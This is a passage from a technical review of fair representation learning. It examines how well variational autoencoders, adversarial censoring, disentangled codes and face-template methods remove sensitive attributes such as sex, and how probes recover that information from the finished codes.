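$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\;\approx\;\frac1b\sum_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid x')\big).$$

The divergence between the two normal distributions in each pair has an exact formula. Their minibatches of 128 each contain 16,384 pairs, which matrix algebra handles quickly. By Jensen's inequality, the pairwise version averaged over the whole population is never less than the compression term, so the result is still an upper bound on leakage.

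The overstatement can be very large, though. Suppose half the population are homeowners with codes around +1, the rest have codes around −1, and both clouds have a standard deviation of 0.1. The code carries 0.69 nats of information about the record. The divergence between a homeowner's code distribution and a non-homeowner's is 200 nats, and half of all pairs are mixed, so the pairwise average is 100 nats. The penalty therefore pushes the two clouds to overlap, even though the split between them has nothing to do with sex.

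For users who know the label in advance, Moyer and colleagues adapt the information bottleneck, a method that keeps what predicts a label and discards the rest of the record. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-(\beta+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of general compression and $\lambda$ that of leakage. Here $\lambda$ does change the terms of trade, because it weighs leakage against accuracy on the label.

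In both versions, only the decoder receives $s$, so neither version needs $s$ after training, unlike the 2015 model. Two applicants with identical records also get the same distribution of codes.

### Why an adversary bounds the wrong side

The adversarial approach starts from a different identity, $I(z;s)=H(s)-H(s\mid z)$. Any classifier $r(s\mid z)$ has an average log-loss of at least $H(s\mid z)$, and therefore

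$$I(z;s)\;\ge\;H(s)+\mathbb E\big[\log r(s\mid z)\big].$$

As before, a network's loss replaces a conditional entropy, but the entropy now has a minus sign, so the estimate is a lower bound on the information rather than an upper bound. It is too low by the average divergence between the true probabilities of $s$ given the code and the classifier's probabilities. The estimate can fall because the encoder has removed $s$, or because it has stored $s$ in a form that this classifier can't decode.

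In the earlier example, the code is 0 for every man and −1 or +1, with equal probability, for each woman. If the groups are equally large, the best logistic regression gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. The adversary therefore estimates the leakage as zero, when it is actually the full 1 bit. The encoder can't reduce this estimate any further, so the penalty does not push it to remove the information.

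Wang and colleagues built the adversarially censored autoencoder on this inequality, as a remedy for the leakage they found in ordinary conditional models:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\,\min_{\psi}\;\;\text{ELBO}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log r_\psi(s\mid z)\big]$$

Training alternates between the adversary's weights $\psi$ and the autoencoder's weights, updating each once per minibatch. In theory the extra term does no harm, because the best possible conditional autoencoder has no leakage to penalise. On the digit task, with $\lambda$ up to 20, the adversary's accuracy approached the 10% expected from guessing, and the ELBO fell only slightly. Raising the weight on the ordinary divergence term to 8 also brought the adversary close to guessing, but it lowered the ELBO more and blurred the generated images. Censoring an autoencoder whose decoder did not receive the digit required a $\lambda$ of 50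 to 100 and severely degraded the generated images, since the decoder had lost its only source of information about which digit to draw.

The comparison between conditional and unconditional decoders is convincing. The near-zero leakage is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues measured it with a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, the same kind that the encoder had been trained against for 100 passes through the data. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on the leakage.

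Other adversarial methods have failed stronger tests. When Moyer and colleagues reimplemented one, its built-in adversary could not predict $s$, but a network trained afterwards did so easily. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, found an even simpler way to recover $s$. They took codes from two adversarial methods with deterministic encoders and applied standard scaling, which shifts and stretches each dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Classifiers that had failed on the raw codes could then predict $s$, even when they were no more complex than the original adversary. Scaling is reversible and cannot add information, so the raw codes already contained the information about $s$. Scaling is also routine, and a vendor might well apply it without intending to recover $s$.

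The obvious response is to train the adversary more, as Moyer and colleagues themselves suggest. They accept that an optimal adversary would do as well as their own bound. Song and colleagues varied the number of adversary updates per encoder update from 1 to 10 and estimated the leakage separately, from the density of the codes. On Adult, the leakage stayed between 0.06 and 0.10 nats. On Heritage Health, it rose from 0.17 to 0.28 nats (within their limit of 0.30), so extra updates didn't reliably reduce leakage there.

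### Limits in place of fixed weights

Neither a regulator nor the producer can tell in advance how much leakage a weight such as $\lambda = 20$ allows, and the producer has to train many models to find out. Song and colleagues instead let the user set a limit $\epsilon$ on the leakage. They maximise the useful information, $I(x;z\mid s)$, subject to $I(z;s)<\epsilon$.

In practice they impose two limits, on two stand-ins for the leakage:

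$$C_1=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big]<\epsilon_1,\qquad C_2=\mathbb E\big[\log r_\psi(s\mid z)-\log p(s)\big]<\epsilon_2.$$

$C_1$ is the autoencoder's usual divergence term and a true upper bound. $C_2$ is the adversary's estimate, which is accurate only if the adversary is optimal. Each limit has its own weight, which training adjusts along with the networks. The weight rises while the code violates the limit and falls once the code satisfies it. If a limit is too strict, the networks may be unable to satisfy it.

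This saves a lot of computation. For each limit on $C_2$, one run produced more informative codes than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights. Song and colleagues also show that the 2013 prototypes, the 2015 autoencoder and several adversarial methods approximately solve the same problem with fixed weights. But the limit a user sets on $C_2$ applies to the adversary's estimate of the leakage, so an $\epsilon_2$ of 0.1 keeps the true leakage below 0.1 nats only if the adversary detects all the information about the attribute in the codes.

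### A matching game in place of the decoder

Gupta and colleagues keep the identity $I(z;s)=I(z;x)-I(z;x\mid s)$ but drop the decoder, which has to model every column of the record. (Gupta had earlier found an error in Moyer and colleagues' Gaussian approximation, which they corrected.) Their replacement is a contrastive estimate, in which a network learns to match a record to its own code among $M$ candidates:

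$$I(z;x\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{f(z,x,s)}}{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{f(z_j,x,s)}}\right]$$

The function $f$ scores how well a code fits a record. All the candidate codes $z_j$ come from people with the same value of $s$, so a code that reveals only sex does not help with the matching, and only information beyond $s$ raises the estimate.

Gupta and colleagues also change the reward for predicting the label. Moyer and colleagues' predictor maximises $I(y;z)$, which conflicts with removing $s$ whenever the label correlates with $s$. Gupta and colleagues instead maximise $I(y;z\mid s)$ by giving the predictor $s$ during training. On the Adult dataset, this lowered the parity gap sharply with a small loss of accuracy, while maximising $I(y;z)$ lost more accuracy for the same reduction. The decoder-based bound kept accuracy high but could not lower the gap as far as the contrastive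 bound.

To compare methods over the whole range of trade-offs, they computed the area over the curve of parity gap against accuracy, where the best score is 1. On the Adult dataset, their method scored 0.307, Song and colleagues' 0.251, an adapted version of Moyer and colleagues' 0.182, and three adversarial methods between 0.087 and 0.155.

The conditional reward can count information that is usable only with $s$. If the label is positive exactly when a yes-or-no code differs from $s$, then $I(y;z\mid s)$ can be a full bit even though the code alone carries no information about the label. Vendors receive codes without $s$, so they could not use that bit. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and justify their choice by its results.

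### The Conditional Privacy Funnel

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) proposes two related objectives. The conditional privacy funnel, used when the task is unknown, keeps as much of the record's information as possible beyond what $s$ provides, while the conditional fairness bottleneck keeps only what predicts the label of a known task. Implementing either takes little more than an existing autoencoder or bottleneck model whose decoder also receives $s$. *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (2024) applies a similar upper bound to face recognition, with a compression term and a conditional reconstruction term.

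De Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, combined the two in the Conditional Privacy Funnel with Side-information, which minimises

$$I(z;s)-\gamma\,I(z;x\mid s)-\beta\,I(y;z\mid s).$$

They published the final version in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, as *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks*. After the usual substitutions, the training loss for one person is

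$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-(1+\gamma)\log p(x\mid z,s)-\beta\log p(y\mid z,s).$$

With $\gamma=\beta=0$, this is the loss of an ordinary conditional autoencoder whose encoder doesn't see $s$. Raising $\gamma$ gives reconstruction more weight relative to leakage, so the funnel can recover information, but a high $\gamma$ protects $s$ less than the ordinary autoencoder does.

The 2022 experiments included more than 6,000 models trained on Adult, a Dutch census dataset, a credit dataset and COMPAS, with $1+\gamma$ and $\beta$ ranging from 1 to 1,024. The fairness bottleneck had the smallest parity gaps on most datasets and leaked little, but its codes had lost most of the record and would be useless for an arbitrary new task. The combined method fell in between, with good accuracy, smaller gaps than predictors trained on the original data, and codes that still allowed good reconstruction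 of the record. Funnels leaked more than bottlenecks because a code that keeps more of $x$ also keeps more of the proxies in it. De Freitas and Geiger report "substantial information leakage" overall. The journal version's abstract is more positive, stating that the method frequently outperforms existing approaches.

De Freitas and Geiger's comparison with the variational fair autoencoder is less informative than it looks, because they left out the MMD penalty that Louizos and colleagues had added to stop it leaking information about $s$. With between 4 and 256 labels per class, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the fair autoencoder leaked substantially more on most datasets. De Freitas and Geiger attribute the leak to the encoder's access to $s$, but in Wang and colleagues' digit experiment, giving the encoder $s$ reduced the leakage.

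The predictor takes $s$ as an input. Setting $s$ to ½ for everyone at decision time, instead of supplying each person's true value, lowered the parity gap and kept accuracy about the same. It also avoids having to collect $s$ from applicants. This works only for the predictor trained with the code, so it doesn't help a vendor who trains a new one.

### Loose bounds and broken ones

The looser an upper bound on the leakage is, the less it protects people. Song and colleagues' $C_1$ is the simplest such bound, and in one of their Adult models it was 9.95 nats while the estimated leakage was 0.08. Nearly all of the 9.95 nats was information about the record beyond $s$. To guarantee less than 0.1 nats of leakage through $C_1$ alone, a producer would have to reduce the information in the whole code to less than 0.1 nats, leaving it almost empty. Gupta and colleagues blame this looseness for the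 method's failure to reach higher accuracy when the user tolerates a larger gap.

Moyer and colleagues' bound subtracts the useful information and is much tighter in principle, but its value depends on $H(x\mid s)$, which nobody knows for real records. Even when training lowers the bound, nobody can tell whether it is now 0.1 nats or 5. The contrastive version has no unknown constant, but its matching estimate can't exceed $\log M$ when the right code is among the $M$ candidates, which is 4.6 nats for 100 candidates. If a code holds 10 nats of information about the record, the bound on leakage can't fall below 5.4 nats, though a yes-or-no attribute holds at most 0.69.

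Adjusting the weights can also destroy the bound. Gupta and colleagues found that doubling the reward for useful information worked better, and used that setting in their main experiments. The penalty is then

$$I(z;x)-2\,I(z;x\mid s)=I(z;s)-I(z;x\mid s).$$

In the two-column example, a code that stores both sex and home ownership has a penalty of 0, the same as an empty code. Removing sex from the code always lowers the penalty, so training still favours it, but a low penalty no longer guarantees that the code leaks little about sex.

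De Freitas and Geiger warn that claims about an information-theoretic objective may not hold for the approximation that a network optimises. Their example is Moyer and colleagues' predictor, whose objective rewards only information about the label. But the bound used to approximate that objective introduces a decoder, which rewards codes that preserve the whole record.

Wang and colleagues' digit experiment unintentionally tests the upper bound. One of the uncensored models gave $s$ only to the decoder. Its ordinary loss is, up to a constant, the bound derived at the start of this section, with a fixed prior in place of $q(z)$. Training therefore minimised an upper bound on the leakage, yet the codes still revealed most of the digits.

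## Can the sensitive information be confined to latent variables of its own?

The penalties described so far are meant to delete $s$ from the code. An alternative is to have the encoder store $s$ only in a few designated variables $b$, and everything else in the remaining variables $z$. The producer then drops $b$, or overwrites it with random noise, before any vendor trains a predictor. Work on disentanglement made this look promising. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that disentanglement consistently correlated with fairer predictions across a wide range of representations and datasets.

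### The Flexibly Fair VAE

Most fair codes suit many prediction tasks but only one sensitive attribute, which the producer must choose before training. Creager and colleagues wanted codes that a producer could adapt afterwards, for example to hide sex for one user, age for another and both for a third. Combinations matter because a predictor that treats women fairly overall may still disadvantage Black women over 60. Their Flexibly Fair VAE takes several yes-or-no attributes $s_1,\dots,s_k$ and reserves one latent variable $b_j$ for each.

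The encoder reads only $x$, so it doesn't need the attributes after training. For $z$ it outputs the usual cloud, but for each $b_j$ it outputs a single number without noise. (Noisy versions of $b$ brought no benefit in their experiments.) One part of the decoder rebuilds the record from $z$ and $b$ together. Another part passes each $b_j$ through the sigmoid function to get the probability that $s_j=1$, which requires no extra weights. Training maximises

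$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z,b)+\alpha\log p(s\mid b)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,b\mid x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big).$$

- The reconstruction term, $\log p(x\mid z,b)$, rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the record.
- The predictiveness term, with weight $\alpha$, rewards each $b_j$ for predicting its own attribute. It ties $b_1$ to sex, say, and not to some other fact about the person.
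- The independence term, with weight $\gamma$, penalises any dependence between $z$ and the $b_j$, or among the $b_j$ themselves. Dimensions within $z$ may depend on one another, because nobody needs to remove them separately.
- The divergence from the prior works as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. It effectively acts only on $z$, since $b$ has no noise and a flat prior.

Nobody can compute the independence term exactly, so the program estimates it with a classifier.

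1. The program encodes a minibatch and marks the resulting codes as real.
2. It makes fake codes by shuffling each $b_j$ separately among the people in the minibatch. Every variable keeps its distribution but loses its relation to the others.
3. A classifier learns to output the probability $D$ that a code is real. If it is as good as possible and sees equal numbers of both kinds, $D/(1-D)$ is the ratio of the two densities in the independence term, and the average of $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ over the real codes is the term itself.
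4. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower that average.

Suppose $b_1$ stores sex and $z$ stores height. Shuffling produces too many tall women and short men, so the classifier can recognise some of the fakes. To stop this, the encoder has to store height in a form that doesn't depend on sex. As with any adversary, a classifier that is too weak will miss some of the dependence.

The producer hides an attribute by dropping its variable, and hides a combination such as "woman over 60" by dropping the variables for both sex and age. An encoder trained with three attributes therefore provides eight codes, depending on which variables the producer drops. The producer can't leave this step to the vendors, because the full code contains every attribute in a known position.

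### What remains after dropping a variable

The independence term makes the remainder independent of $b_j$, not of $s_j$ itself. Let $r$ be everything left after the producer drops $b_j$. The chain rule gives

$$I(r;s_j)\;\le\;I(r;b_j)+H(s_j\mid b_j).$$

Raising $\gamma$ lowers $I(r;b_j)$, and raising $\alpha$ lowers $H(s_j\mid b_j)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once $b_j$ is known. The guarantee requires both to be small.

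For example, suppose that $b$ is "yes" for 40% of people and $z$ is "yes" for one person in six, independently of $b$. Everyone with at least one "yes" is a woman and everyone else is a man, so the sexes are equally common. Guessing sex from $b$ is right 90% of the time, and the independence term is exactly zero. After the producer drops $b$, guessing from $z$ is still right 67% of the time. Dropping a variable that predicts sex well but imperfectly can therefore leave substantial information about sex in the remaining variables.

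Correlated attributes cause the same problem here as in other disentangled codes. If a producer drops only the age variable, the marital status variable may still contain information about age.

### Tests on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues froze each trained encoder, dropped the relevant variables, and trained a new neural network to predict a label the encoder had never seen. They repeated this over many settings to trace the trade-off between accuracy and the demographic parity gap. They mainly compared their method with FactorVAE and β-VAE, two disentanglement methods that don't use the attributes in training. For these, they dropped the dimension that correlated most with the attribute.

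The easiest test used DSpritesUnfair, synthetic images of white shapes on a black background, sampled so that an object's shape correlates with its horizontal position. The sensitive attributes were shape and scale, and the label was horizontal position. When shape was the attribute to hide, the Flexibly Fair VAE removed almost all of the parity gap and lost very little accuracy, while none of the alternatives reduced the gap by more than about 5 percentage points. A higher $\alpha$ also made shape harder to predict from the remainder, which is consistent with the inequality above.

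At these settings, the remainder was less predictive of shape than the other five properties of the images are. If the classifier used for this check was strong enough, the remainder must have lost some information about horizontal position, which correlates with shape by design.

Communities and Crime has statistics for 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The three sensitive attributes, which correlate with one another, were the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the share of residents who do not speak English well. The label was the rate of violent crime. The Flexibly Fair VAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives at the same gap, but not for every combination of attributes.

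CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was the hardest dataset. The sensitive attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male", chosen because they correlate only weakly with one another, and the label to predict was heavy makeup. Training against a classifier didn't scale to these images, so Creager and colleagues estimated the independence term from the densities of the codes in each minibatch, which gives a biased estimate. Neither the Flexibly Fair VAE nor β-VAE was best across all three single attributes and twelve pairs. For people who are neither chubby nor wearing glasses, the Flexibly Fair VAE found no solution with a low parity gap at any setting. Creager and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that fairness for subgroups is difficult.

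### A separate code for what the label and the attribute share

The Flexibly Fair VAE doesn't use the label $y$ in training. Many later methods do, and try to split the code into one part that predicts $y$ and another that predicts the sensitive attribute $s$. Jang and Wang (2024), in *FADES*, argue that this is impossible when $y$ and $s$ correlate. If one part determines $y$ and the other determines $s$, the two parts share at least as much information as $y$ and $s$ do (0.037 bits for income and sex in Adult), so they can't be independent. With imperfect predictors the conflict is milder, but training for accurate prediction still works against training for independence.

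Their solution is to add a code $z_r$ for the shared information. The model has four parts, of which $z_y$ and $z_r$ together predict the label, $z_s$ and $z_r$ together predict the attribute, and $z_x$ holds the rest, such as the background of a photograph. If $z_r$ holds everything that links $y$ and $s$, the two are independent once $z_r$ is known, and $z_y$ and $z_s$ no longer need to overlap. The main penalty measures any remaining link:

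$$\tfrac12\big[I(\hat y;s\mid z_r)+I(\hat s;y\mid z_r)\big]$$

To estimate $I(\hat y;s\mid z_r)$, the program combines one person's $z_r$ with the $z_y$ of everyone in the minibatch and averages the predicted labels. It then repeats this with only the $z_y$ of people with the same $s$. If the averages agree, knowing $s$ adds nothing to the prediction.

The encoder could easily avoid separating $y$ from $s$ by putting everything about both into $z_r$. A further term therefore rewards uncertainty about both when only $z_r$ is known. This term's weight needs careful tuning. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, unfairness rose again when the weight exceeded 0.5, perhaps because the encoder began moving shared information back into $z_y$ and $z_s$. An independence term like Creager and colleagues' keeps the parts of the code separate.

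The model can also swap parts of the code between photographs. Replacing only $z_s$ changes a person's apparent sex. Replacing $z_s$ and $z_r$ together also adds makeup to women and moustaches to men, although training used no labels for either.

### The choice that the shared code exposes

Whoever builds the predictor now has to decide whether to give it $z_r$. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and the label is positive for anyone who has a degree and works full time. Half of each sex have degrees, regardless of their hours, but 80% of men and 50% of women work full time. Full-time work is the shared part, because once we know whether an applicant works full time, knowing their sex doesn't help us predict the label.

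A predictor that receives both facts is always right, and approves 40% of men and 25% of women. If the producer withholds full-time work, the most accurate predictor approves everyone with a degree, which gives a parity gap of zero and an accuracy of 82.5%. So the shared code makes the disputed information easy to identify, but accuracy and parity still conflict. Whether working hours are a legitimate basis for a decision is a legal and moral question that no training objective can settle.

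Dropping the whole shared part also loses more accuracy than parity requires. Someone who knew all three facts could approve 32.5% of each sex and be right 92.5% of the time. Withholding full-time work removes the differences within each sex as well as the difference between the sexes. A code that stores working hours relative to the group average, as the 2015 model can, keeps more of the differences within each sex.

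Jang and Wang drop the shared part and give their predictors only $z_y$. Their results on Adult, with sex as $s$, contradict their conclusion that $z_y$ leaks no sensitive information. Predictions from $z_y$ were 84.5% accurate and had a parity gap of 16.2 percentage points, while a $z_y$ independent of sex would give a gap of zero. Liu and colleagues' network without any fairness penalty had a gap of 16.5 points on Adult at 85.6% accuracy. The data preparation may differ, but the comparison suggests that the split did little to reduce the gap. One reason is that Jang and Wang tuned every method for equalized odds, which conflicts with parity when base rates differ.

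A parity gap also sets a lower bound on leakage, because a vendor can use the prediction itself as a guess at $s$. The balanced accuracy of that guess (its average accuracy across the two groups) is 50% plus half the gap. With a gap of 16.2 points, a vendor can therefore guess sex from $z_y$ with a balanced accuracy of at least 58%, and a probe trained to predict sex would probably do better.

### The 2026 successor with opponent classifiers

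*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) keeps the same four parts but changes the penalties. It trains one opponent classifier to predict $s$ from $z_y$ and another to predict $y$ from $z_s$, while training the encoder to make both predictions as uncertain as possible. Another term encourages $z_r$ to hold what the label and attribute share and nothing more.

The encoder minimises only a lower bound on the conditional mutual information, although they describe it as minimising that quantity directly. The term for $z_s$ should measure what $z_s$ reveals about the label when $z_r$ is already known, but the opponent receives only $z_s$. A $z_s$ that reveals nothing about the label on its own would therefore satisfy the penalty, even if it revealed the label completely when combined with $z_r$, as in the earlier example of a code that predicts the label only together with $s$.

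The table compares the three models, with each cell giving accuracy, parity gap and equalized odds gap, in that order. Both gaps are in percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger. Sex is the sensitive attribute in every row. The face results come from Ma and colleagues, and the Adult results come from Jang and Wang.

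| Task | Flexibly Fair VAE | FADES | CAD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 89.2% / 7.2 / 7.6 | 91.8% / 13.5 / 3.4 | 93.9% / 6.5 / 2.1 |
| UTKFace, over 35 | 76.6% / 20.1 / 26.9 | 81.2% / 13.9 / 5.9 | 82.8% / 13.7 / 4.5 |
| Adult, high income | 80.2% / 9.2 / 6.3 | 84.5% / 16.2 / 9.6 | not tested |

FADES is more accurate than the Flexibly Fair VAE on every task, but its parity gap is larger on two of the three. CAD-VAE has the best figures on both face tasks. However, the longer version of the paper, *CAD-VAE* (2025), reports 92.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 11.2 points for CAD-VAE on the smiling task, which is a larger gap than the Flexibly Fair VAE's. The figures for all the competing methods are the same in both versions.

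Harder labels leave much larger gaps. According to the longer version, predictions of whether a face is "attractive" had a parity gap of 29 points between the sexes. This was the smallest gap of the seven methods tested, but it means anyone can guess sex from $z_y$ with a balanced accuracy of at least 64.5%. A stronger correlation between the label and $s$ in the training data also lowers accuracy and widens the gap. In a test on coloured digits, with colour as $s$, Ma and colleagues raised the share of training images whose colour matched their digit to 95%. CAD-VAE's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 86.7%, and its parity gap grew from 10.8 points to 16.7.

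Ma and colleagues assessed leakage using these gaps and a two-dimensional plot of the codes, in which the colours looked evenly mixed. They didn't report training a new classifier to recover $s$ from the finished $z_y$. Both this method and FADES also need the label during training, so the producer must know the task in advance. A vendor with a different task would need a new split, because different labels share different information with $s$.

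### Face-recognition templates

A face-recognition system stores a list of numbers, called a template, for each enrolled person. Templates reveal sex and ethnicity even though nobody trained the system to store them. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, remove one such attribute from the templates of an existing system. (The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called the method VLEED.)

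Their variational autoencoder splits a 512-dimensional template into two latents. The 32-dimensional "class latent" has a separate prior for each group, which encourages it to hold the attribute. The "template latent" holds the rest, and a decoder rebuilds the original template from both. The encoder also learns to prevent an auxiliary classifier from predicting the attribute confidently, and another loss term keeps two templates of the same person similar. After training, the system stores only the template latent's mean, rescaled to unit length.

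Complete removal is impossible here because a template that identifies its owner perfectly also determines the owner's sex. The method can therefore protect only people whose labelled templates an attacker doesn't already have. Öztürk and colleagues trained four types of attacker on finished templates from one dataset, tested them on different people from other datasets, and reported the highest balanced accuracy any of them achieved. They measured usefulness as the share of matching pairs the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in a thousand.

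| | Sex | Ethnicity (four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Best attacker, original templates | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| Matches accepted, original templates | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Leakage limit for the new templates | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Matches accepted within that limit | 82.4% | 79.6% |

The best of ten earlier methods accepted 76.7% of matches while staying within the limit for sex. The deep variational privacy funnel, from the previous section, accepted 8.2%. An older autoencoder that also splits templates into an identity part and an attribute part accepted less than 0.1% once leakage of sex fell below 92%.

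Most of TEMPER's success, though, comes from compression rather than from separating the attribute. The encoder starts from principal component analysis, which compresses the data without using the attribute labels. Keeping only the top 22 components reduced the best attacker's accuracy on sex from 96.0% to 58.4%, and training with the labels reduced it further to 52.2%. With 256 dimensions, leakage stayed at 95.5% or more however heavily Öztürk and colleagues weighted the privacy penalty. In a 42-dimensional version, removing the variational autoencoder, including the class latent, raised leakage only from 51.7% to 52.6% and left the share of accepted matches almost unchanged. The autoencoder did make the result more reliable, since leakage stayed within the limit in all three training runs with it but in only one of three without it.

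One variant applied the privacy penalty to noisy samples but still stored means. The auxiliary classifier scored at most 51.8% on sex, but a new attacker trained on the means scored at least 62.2%.

The results for ethnicity also depend on the attacker's data. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the people in the test set and attacked the other half, every version they tested exceeded the 27.5% limit for ethnicity. The two least leaky versions reached 28.7% and 30.0%, and one that had leaked 36.2% now leaked 53.4%. For sex, one version stayed within its limit.

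### Noise instead of deletion

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without a variational autoencoder. It attaches two small trainable networks to a large image model, which is left unchanged. One network produces a task part and the other a sensitive part. Penalties discourage the two parts from overlapping and the task part from depending on $s$. The method then limits the size of the sensitive part, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the task part. A classifier trained with a direct penalty on its parity gap predicts the label from the result.

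On CelebA, with smiling as the label and sex as $s$, this raised accuracy from 89.6% to 93.1% and lowered the parity gap from 16.4 to 9.1 points, compared with the same image model without any fairness measures. To test leakage, Tang and colleagues trained new attackers on each part. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

| What the attacker sees | Sex (label: smiling) | Age (label: big nose) |
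|---|---|---|
| Sensitive part, no noise | 99.0% | 80.1% |
| Sensitive part with noise | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Task part | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| Both parts joined | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Both joined, attacker with 10 hidden layers | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Both joined, average of 50 noise draws | 92.3% | 76.3% |

The low scores for the joined parts are misleading. The joined version contains the whole task part, so an attacker could ignore the noisy numbers and score 68.6% when predicting sex. The attackers evidently failed to learn to ignore them, even with more layers.

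Averaging also cancels much of the noise, as it does for sampled codes. FairNVT draws new noise every time it processes a photograph, so anyone who can submit the same photograph 50 times can average the outputs and recover sex almost as well as from the sensitive part itself. Dropping the sensitive part would prevent this attack, but the leak in the task part would remain. Tang and colleagues warn that the task part may not be reliable as a debiased representation for other tasks.

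## How much of the sensitive attribute can be recovered from the finished codes?

Published results for the variational fair autoencoder on the Adult dataset range from almost no recovery of sex to a probe that predicts it correctly for 88% of people. The tests used different probes and penalty weights, and they may not have probed the same numbers.

### Logistic regression and random forests

Louizos and colleagues trained two probes to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished codes. Logistic regression uses only a weighted sum of the code's dimensions, while a random forest averages many decision trees and can also detect nonlinear patterns. On German Credit, the codes from all the methods they compared looked invariant. On Adult, the random forest detected sex in the 2013 prototype codes, and the fair autoencoder removed it best. On Heritage Health, logistic regression could not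 recover the attribute from the fair autoencoder's codes, but the random forest predicted it better than chance. Without the MMD penalty, both probes beat chance.

Only 15% of the Health patients went to hospital, and every label classifier predicted "no hospital stay" for everyone. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the less leaky codes were still useful.

Two other datasets have exact figures. On Amazon reviews, $s$ was which of two product categories a review came from, so guessing is right half the time. Across twelve pairings, the random forest recovered $s$ from the codes with 53.3% to 56.2% accuracy, and logistic regression with 56.2% to 59.9%. On the Yale B face photographs, $s$ was one of five lighting directions. Logistic regression identified the direction 96.1% of the time from the raw images and 56.5% of the time from the codes. The random forest's accuracy fell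 from 95.2% to 43.5%. These are large reductions, but both scores from the codes are still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common directions.

Logistic regression beat the random forest on Yale B and on all twelve Amazon pairings, although Louizos and colleagues chose the forest as the more powerful probe. Logistic regression probably did better because each split in a decision tree uses only one dimension. If a leak consists of a small shift in each of 50 dimensions, a weighted sum adds the shifts up, while each split in a tree uses only weak evidence. The forest has the advantage when the leak is a difference in spread. Even if both probes fail, the codes can still contain a good deal of information about the sensitive attribute.

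### Neural probes

In 2018, Moyer and colleagues rebuilt the 2015 model and trained four neural network probes to predict $s$ from its codes. The probes had zero to three hidden layers of 64 units each, and the one with no hidden layers amounts to logistic regression. They trained every probe after the encoder was finished, even for the adversarial method, which already had an adversary. The table gives their main results, where $s$ is sex for Adult and age for German Credit.

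| Method | Adult: probe | Adult: label | German: probe | German: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial method | 88.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 77.6% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

On the Adult dataset, the fair autoencoder's codes revealed sex almost as well as the adversarial method's did. Moyer and colleagues' own codes leaked the least under all four probes, with label accuracy no lower than the fair autoencoder's, but they still leaked some information about sex. Moyer and colleagues could reproduce the low leakage figure from 2015 only when they used logistic regression as the probe.

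Probe accuracy gives a lower limit on the leakage in bits. If a probe is wrong for a share $e$ of people, its answers leave at most $H(e)$ bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no attribute, where $H(e)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. Hence

$$I(z;s)\;\ge\;H(0.325)-H(e).$$

If we take the test scores at face value, the fair autoencoder's codes held at least 0.39 of the 0.91 bits needed to specify sex, and Moyer and colleagues' codes held at least 0.14. The income label alone carries 0.037 bits about sex, so the correlation between income and sex cannot account for leaks this large.

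The fair autoencoder's encoder takes sex, $s$, as an input along with the rest of the record. If the penalty fails to prevent it, the codes can reveal more about sex than the rest of the record does.

The German results are much weaker evidence. Two of the three probe scores are below the rate for always guessing the larger group, which reflects noise or a poorly trained probe. With 200 people in the test set, the standard error of such a score would be about 3 percentage points. Moyer and colleagues say that this dataset does not separate the methods. The adversarial method had the worst combination of results, since its codes apparently revealed age while its label predictions were no better than a constant guess. The 2015 test on German Credit used sex as $s$, so its results aren't comparable with these.

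The Adult figures also warrant caution. They come from a reimplementation by researchers proposing a rival method, who used 30-dimensional codes where the original had 50. The researchers also acknowledge correcting a bug in their evaluation code. Louizos and colleagues didn't publish their kernel's bandwidth, so nobody can be sure that the rebuilt penalty worked as the original did.

Plots of the codes were a poor guide to how much of the sensitive attribute could be recovered. Both papers include two-dimensional maps of the fair autoencoder's Adult codes, made with t-SNE, which places similar codes near each other. Men and women were practically indistinguishable in the 2015 map, but the 2018 map had regions containing only women.

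### An automated search for the best probe

Cerrato and colleagues selected the probe with automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of model, preprocessing steps and settings and keeps the best. They tested eight methods on six datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank-marketing dataset, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii). They picked the two states because the automated search predicted race from the raw records much better there than linear models did, which makes race hard to remove.

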